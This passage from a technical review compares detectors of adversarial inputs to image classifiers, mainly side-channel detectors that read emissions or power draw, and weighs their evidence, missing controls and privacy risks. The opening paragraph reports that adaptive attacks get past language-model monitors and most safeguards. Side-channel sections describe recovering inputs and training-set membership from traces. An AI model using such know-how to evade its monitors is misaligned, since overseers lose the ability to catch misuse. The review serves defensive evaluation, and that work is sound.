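The story prompts that Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive red teaming" are static attacks, because a language model wrote each one in a single attempt without feedback from the detector. A story can make a harmful request harmless, so another model checked that the replies were really harmful. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks on activation-based monitors. Text-based defences have done little better. Nasr and colleagues (2025), whom they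 cite, found that adaptive attacks can bypass most existing safeguards.

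## Auxiliary-signal and output-only detectors compared

An auxiliary signal is worth collecting only if a detector that uses it catches attacks that a simpler one would miss. Testing this requires running both detectors on the same model and inputs, at the same false positive rate. For side channels, the most complete test of this kind is Ding and colleagues' comparison of EMShepherd with four software detectors.

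### Five detectors on the same clothing images

All five detectors protected the same small network, LeNet-5, which classified pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Each detector could flag at most 10% of benign images. Ding and colleagues give a detection rate for each of the ten classes an attacker might target. The table shows each detector's average and lowest rates across these classes.

| Detector | What it reads | PGD ($L_2$), average | C&W, average | PGD, worst class | C&W, worst class |
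|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMShepherd | label and emissions | 91% | 94% | 67% | 66% |
| MagNet | image | 86% | 68% | 81% | 62% |
| Feature squeezing | scores for the image and a simplified copy | 58% | 69% | 40% | 62% |
| Kernel density | last hidden layer | 54% | 58% | 42% | 45% |
| NIC | every layer | 54% | 82% | 41% | 74% |

EMShepherd has the best average against both attacks, although it has access to less information about the model and the image than the others do. Against PGD, however, it is five points ahead of MagNet overall but averages 70% to MagNet's 86% on T-shirts, coats and shirts. An attacker who can choose the target class would choose one of these. Judged by the worst class, MagNet is better against PGD and NIC against C&W, though neither does well against both.

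The comparison provides little evidence about output-only detectors because feature squeezing is the only one it includes. Ding and colleagues describe MagNet as using only the image. The comparison omits the noise-shift test, which caught 99% of static PGD examples on CIFAR-10 using only outputs.

The software detectors also did much worse here than in their designers' own tests. NIC had caught every gradient-based attack on three MNIST models with a false positive rate below 4%, but here it caught 54% of PGD examples with a false positive rate of 10%. Part of the drop may be because clothing is harder to classify than digits, and some of the rest may be due to the detectors' settings. Xu and colleagues combined several squeezers and chose the best combination for each dataset, whereas Ding and colleagues mention only reducing colour levels when they describe feature squeezing. Reducing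 colour levels works well on digits, which are already nearly black and white, but it removes detail from greyscale pictures of clothing.

All the attacks were static, and the results come from one small dataset. Ding and colleagues do not report such a comparison for CIFAR-10, where EMShepherd raised many more false alarms.

### AdvScan's table of earlier methods

Paul and Zuzak also compare their detector with earlier ones, but they did not run those detectors themselves. They copied published results into a table headed as a comparison with side-channel methods.

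| Detector | Signal | Data | "Detection accuracy" | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | dropout uncertainty and kernel density | images | 92.6% | – |
| MANDA | position relative to normal data and the class boundary | network traffic | 98.41% | 0.26 ms |
| EMShepherd | emissions | images | above 90% | 169 ms |
| AdvHunter | performance counters | images | 98.74% | – |
| AdvScan | power draw | images and spoken keywords | 99.984% | 2.623 ms |

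Two of the four earlier methods, Feinman and colleagues' detector and MANDA, don't use a side channel. MANDA protects systems that look for intrusions in network traffic, and it flags inputs that lie close to the class boundary or whose predicted label doesn't fit the surrounding data. A fair comparison of the two would involve testing them on the same kind of data. *NetDiffuser* (2026), which presents an attack on such systems, tests it against both detectors on network data, after adapting Feinman and colleagues' detector from images.

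The percentages also measure different things. The 92.6% appears to be the ROC-AUC that Feinman and colleagues reported on MNIST, not an accuracy. EMShepherd's figure comes with a false positive rate of up to 10%. The 99.984% is the share of all inputs, including benign ones, that AdvScan judged correctly on one of its two microcontrollers, although the paper's abstract gives the same number as the share of adversarial examples detected. The delays aren't directly comparable either, because EMShepherd's starts when the model finishes, while AdvScan's includes the model's running time.

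So the table can't show that AdvScan is more accurate than any of the other four detectors, because Paul and Zuzak didn't run any of them on their own inputs.

### The control that is missing

EMShepherd and AdvScan are both designed for a defender who sees only the model's output label, so neither needed to be compared with a detector that uses the model's full list of scores. But without that comparison, we can't tell whether the side-channel trace contains new evidence of an attack or only indirectly reveals the scores that the vendor has hidden.

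The difference is easy to state formally. Let $A$ record whether an input is adversarial, $S$ be the model's scores and $T$ the trace. Mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it splits into two parts:

$$I(A;S,T)=I(A;S)+I(A;T\mid S).$$

The last term is what the trace adds once the scores are known. It would be zero if the trace were a copy of the scores plus unrelated noise, even if a detector using only the trace caught many attacks.

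Suppose a detector that uses the label and the trace catches 90% of attacks. If the scores alone catch 95%, and adding the trace still gives 95%, the trace is only a substitute for the scores. If the scores alone catch 70% and adding the trace raises that to 92%, the trace must contain information that the scores lack, perhaps a remnant of the original class in the early layers.

EMShepherd is more likely than AdvScan to pass this test because it reads the convolutional layers, which run before the network computes its scores, while AdvScan reads only the layer that computes them.

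Both teams could have run the control without much difficulty. EMShepherd's last stage already takes lists of class scores, so Ding and colleagues could have given it the model's real scores. Paul and Zuzak recorded the last layer's ten values in their experiment with altered zeros, but they used them to explain the power signal, not to build a second detector for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues' test of probes for language models had the right design because they measured the probe, the text classifier and the combination on the same exchanges.

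No published test of an emission or power detector appears to include this control. Bouhlal and Brust came closest with a test of operation timings, which added little to detection based on statistics of the model's outputs.

A trace can reveal scores. Coqueret and colleagues explain why for one common piece of microcontroller software. To find the highest score, the program loads each score from memory in turn and compares it with the highest so far, and each load affects the chip's emissions. Recovering the scores took 1.9 million traces to learn how each score affects the emissions and another 1,000 for the attack. A detector with a single trace couldn't measure the scores that precisely, but it may not need to, because a rough estimate of how far the top score leads the rest would be enough to flag many C&W and PGD examples.

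### A similar comparison for another task

Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, made nearly the same comparison as the missing one, but for a privacy attack called membership inference. The attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This is possible because models tend to be more confident, and more often right, about examples they trained on.

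They compared an attacker who saw the full list of scores with one who saw only labels and one who saw only power traces. The 16 test settings combined four image datasets, two kinds of network and two microcontrollers, one of them from the same family as a chip in AdvScan's tests. Power traces gave a higher ROC-AUC than labels in 11 settings and a lower one than the full scores in all 16. The average ROC-AUC was 0.76 for scores, 0.72 for traces and 0.68 for labels.

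We would expect this pattern if the trace were a noisy copy of the scores, and two other results support that interpretation. The strongest signal came from the end of the computation, around the step that picks the highest score. Sanjaya and Mishra also tried to recover one network's outputs from its traces. They identified the predicted class 62% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common class, and got some information about the network's confidence and the gap between its two highest scores.

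The result doesn't settle the question for adversarial inputs. Evidence of membership lies mostly in the model's output, so a trace is unlikely to add much, whereas an altered image may also leave evidence in earlier layers. The main comparison also tests scores and traces separately, so it doesn't measure how well they would work together. The three attackers also had unequal resources, since the one with labels could query the model repeatedly to find how far an image was from the class boundary, and the one with traces averaged five recordings of each image.

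### What a trace gives away

Ding and colleagues list privacy among EMShepherd's advantages, because a hospital could let an outside company run the detector without sharing any scans. But a trace that depends on the scan also contains information about it. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) recovered a network's inputs from a single side-channel measurement when the network's architecture was known. *I Know What You See* (2018) recovered images from the power draw of an accelerator while it was classifying them. The outside company might therefore be able to reconstruct part of a scan from the traces it receives.

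Sanjaya and Mishra's attack adds a risk for the people whose records trained the model. The attacker mainly needs physical access to the device while it runs, which anyone operating a power detector already has. The attacker also needs a similar device to practise on and data like the training data.

The severity of the risk depends on the model. The highest ROC-AUC, 0.91, was for a network that had largely memorised its training images, classifying 94% of them correctly but only 19% of new ones. The attack recognised 20% of that network's training images while wrongly identifying 1% of other images as training data. For a digit classifier that was 92% accurate on new images, the ROC-AUC was 0.62, and the attack recognised 1.4% of the training images at the same error rate, hardly better than guessing. When the researchers trained that classifier on 200 images instead of 2,000, the ROC-AUC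 rose to 0.79. Small training sets are common in medicine, where the mere fact that a patient's data was used for training may reveal a diagnosis.

A defender can limit the exposure by processing traces on the device and deleting them. AdvScan can work this way. EMShepherd sent its recordings to a separate computer, where anyone with access could have copied them.

### Costs and evidence

The table compares the main families of detector. The detection figures come from different datasets and tasks, so readers can't use them to rank the families, and Paul and Zuzak's table can't be used to rank detectors for the same reason.

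| Signal | Defender needs | Extra equipment | Added delay | Recalibration | Privacy exposure | Static evidence | Adaptive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | scores, usually the image | none | none, or up to hundreds of model runs | new model | detector sees scores, often images | 99% of PGD on CIFAR-10 (noise-shift test) | same test fell to 0% |
| Activations and gradients | weights and running model | none | up to 28% of running time (NIC) | new model | detector sees the model's internals | at least 91% of each attack on CIFAR-10 (NIC) | four later detectors fell to 0% |
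| Emissions | label, room for a probe | probe, amplifier, oscilloscope | 169 ms | new model or device, changed surroundings | traces may reveal inputs | 91–94% on Fashion-MNIST (EMShepherd) | no credible test |
| Power draw | label, access to the supply or chip | resistor and converter, or built-in sensor | 1.65 ms (AdvScan), 140 ms (UniGuard) | new model or chip, ageing | traces may reveal inputs and training data | 40 errors in 318,400 inputs (AdvScan) | UniGuard resisted a tightly limited attack |
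| Event counts | label, administrator rights | none | little, unless runs are repeated | new software or computer | counts may reveal training data | accuracy of 99.25% at best (AdvHunter) | none known |
| Query history | every query | storage | one lookup per query | changed customer habits | record of customers' queries | every attack caught (Blacklight) | at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time |
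| Second sensor | readings from all sensors | the sensor | several video frames | moved sensors, clock drift | more data about the surroundings | up to 99% (PercepGuard) | 99% in simulation, with speed readings |

The entry on event counts and training data is based on a method that Sanjaya and Mishra cite, which uses a graphics processor's counters for membership inference.

Physical detectors have a better record in the last column than activation-based detectors, but only because nobody has attacked the physical ones as hard. The delays also overstate AdvScan's advantage over EMShepherd, because AdvScan was tested on very small models and EMShepherd on a larger chip with longer traces.

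### Sealed models that return only a label

A side channel can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's scores, because some defenders can't get the scores. Output-only detectors are much less effective when the model returns only a label. With labels alone, for example, the feature-squeezing score can only be 0 or 2, but on MNIST the detector relied on probability shifts far too small to change a label. The noise-shift test would also be less effective, since noise usually failed to restore the original label.

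A customer who has the images can also use a detector such as MagNet, which compares an image with its reconstruction and needs nothing from the model. MagNet caught 86% of PGD examples in Ding and colleagues' test. Paul and Zuzak argue that such methods take too much time and memory for a microcontroller, but AdvScan also needs memory. Each of its templates has 5,000 samples and would take up 10 kilobytes in the format they describe, so ten classes would need 100 kilobytes. The similar chip in Sanjaya and Mishra's experiments has 256 kilobytes of permanent storage. The space used by the ten templates could instead hold 100,000 one-byte weights, which may be enough for a small autoencoder.

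The argument about time is also weaker than it looks. By Paul and Zuzak's own figures, running the model again on a simplified copy of the input would take 0.96 milliseconds, while AdvScan takes 1.65 milliseconds to process a trace. AdvScan would be faster for a larger model, because its processing time doesn't grow with the model.

A customer who trusts the vendor could simply ask for the scores. But in AdvScan's threat model the vendor may be the attacker, and its program could return harmless-looking scores with every wrong label. Faking the power draw would be harder, though Han and colleagues' attacks on power monitors suggest that it may not be much harder for a vendor who wrote the program.

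Side-channel detection is easiest to justify when the defender can't see the inputs or can't add software to the device. A probe beside the chip doesn't slow the model down, and it keeps recording even if an attacker takes over the device's software. A hospital with a sealed diagnostic machine and confidential scans may have no realistic alternative to an emissions detector. At EMShepherd's false positive rate of 10%, a hospital that processed 200 scans a day would have to review about 20 false alarms daily. The detection rates at that false positive rate are known only for pictures of clothing.
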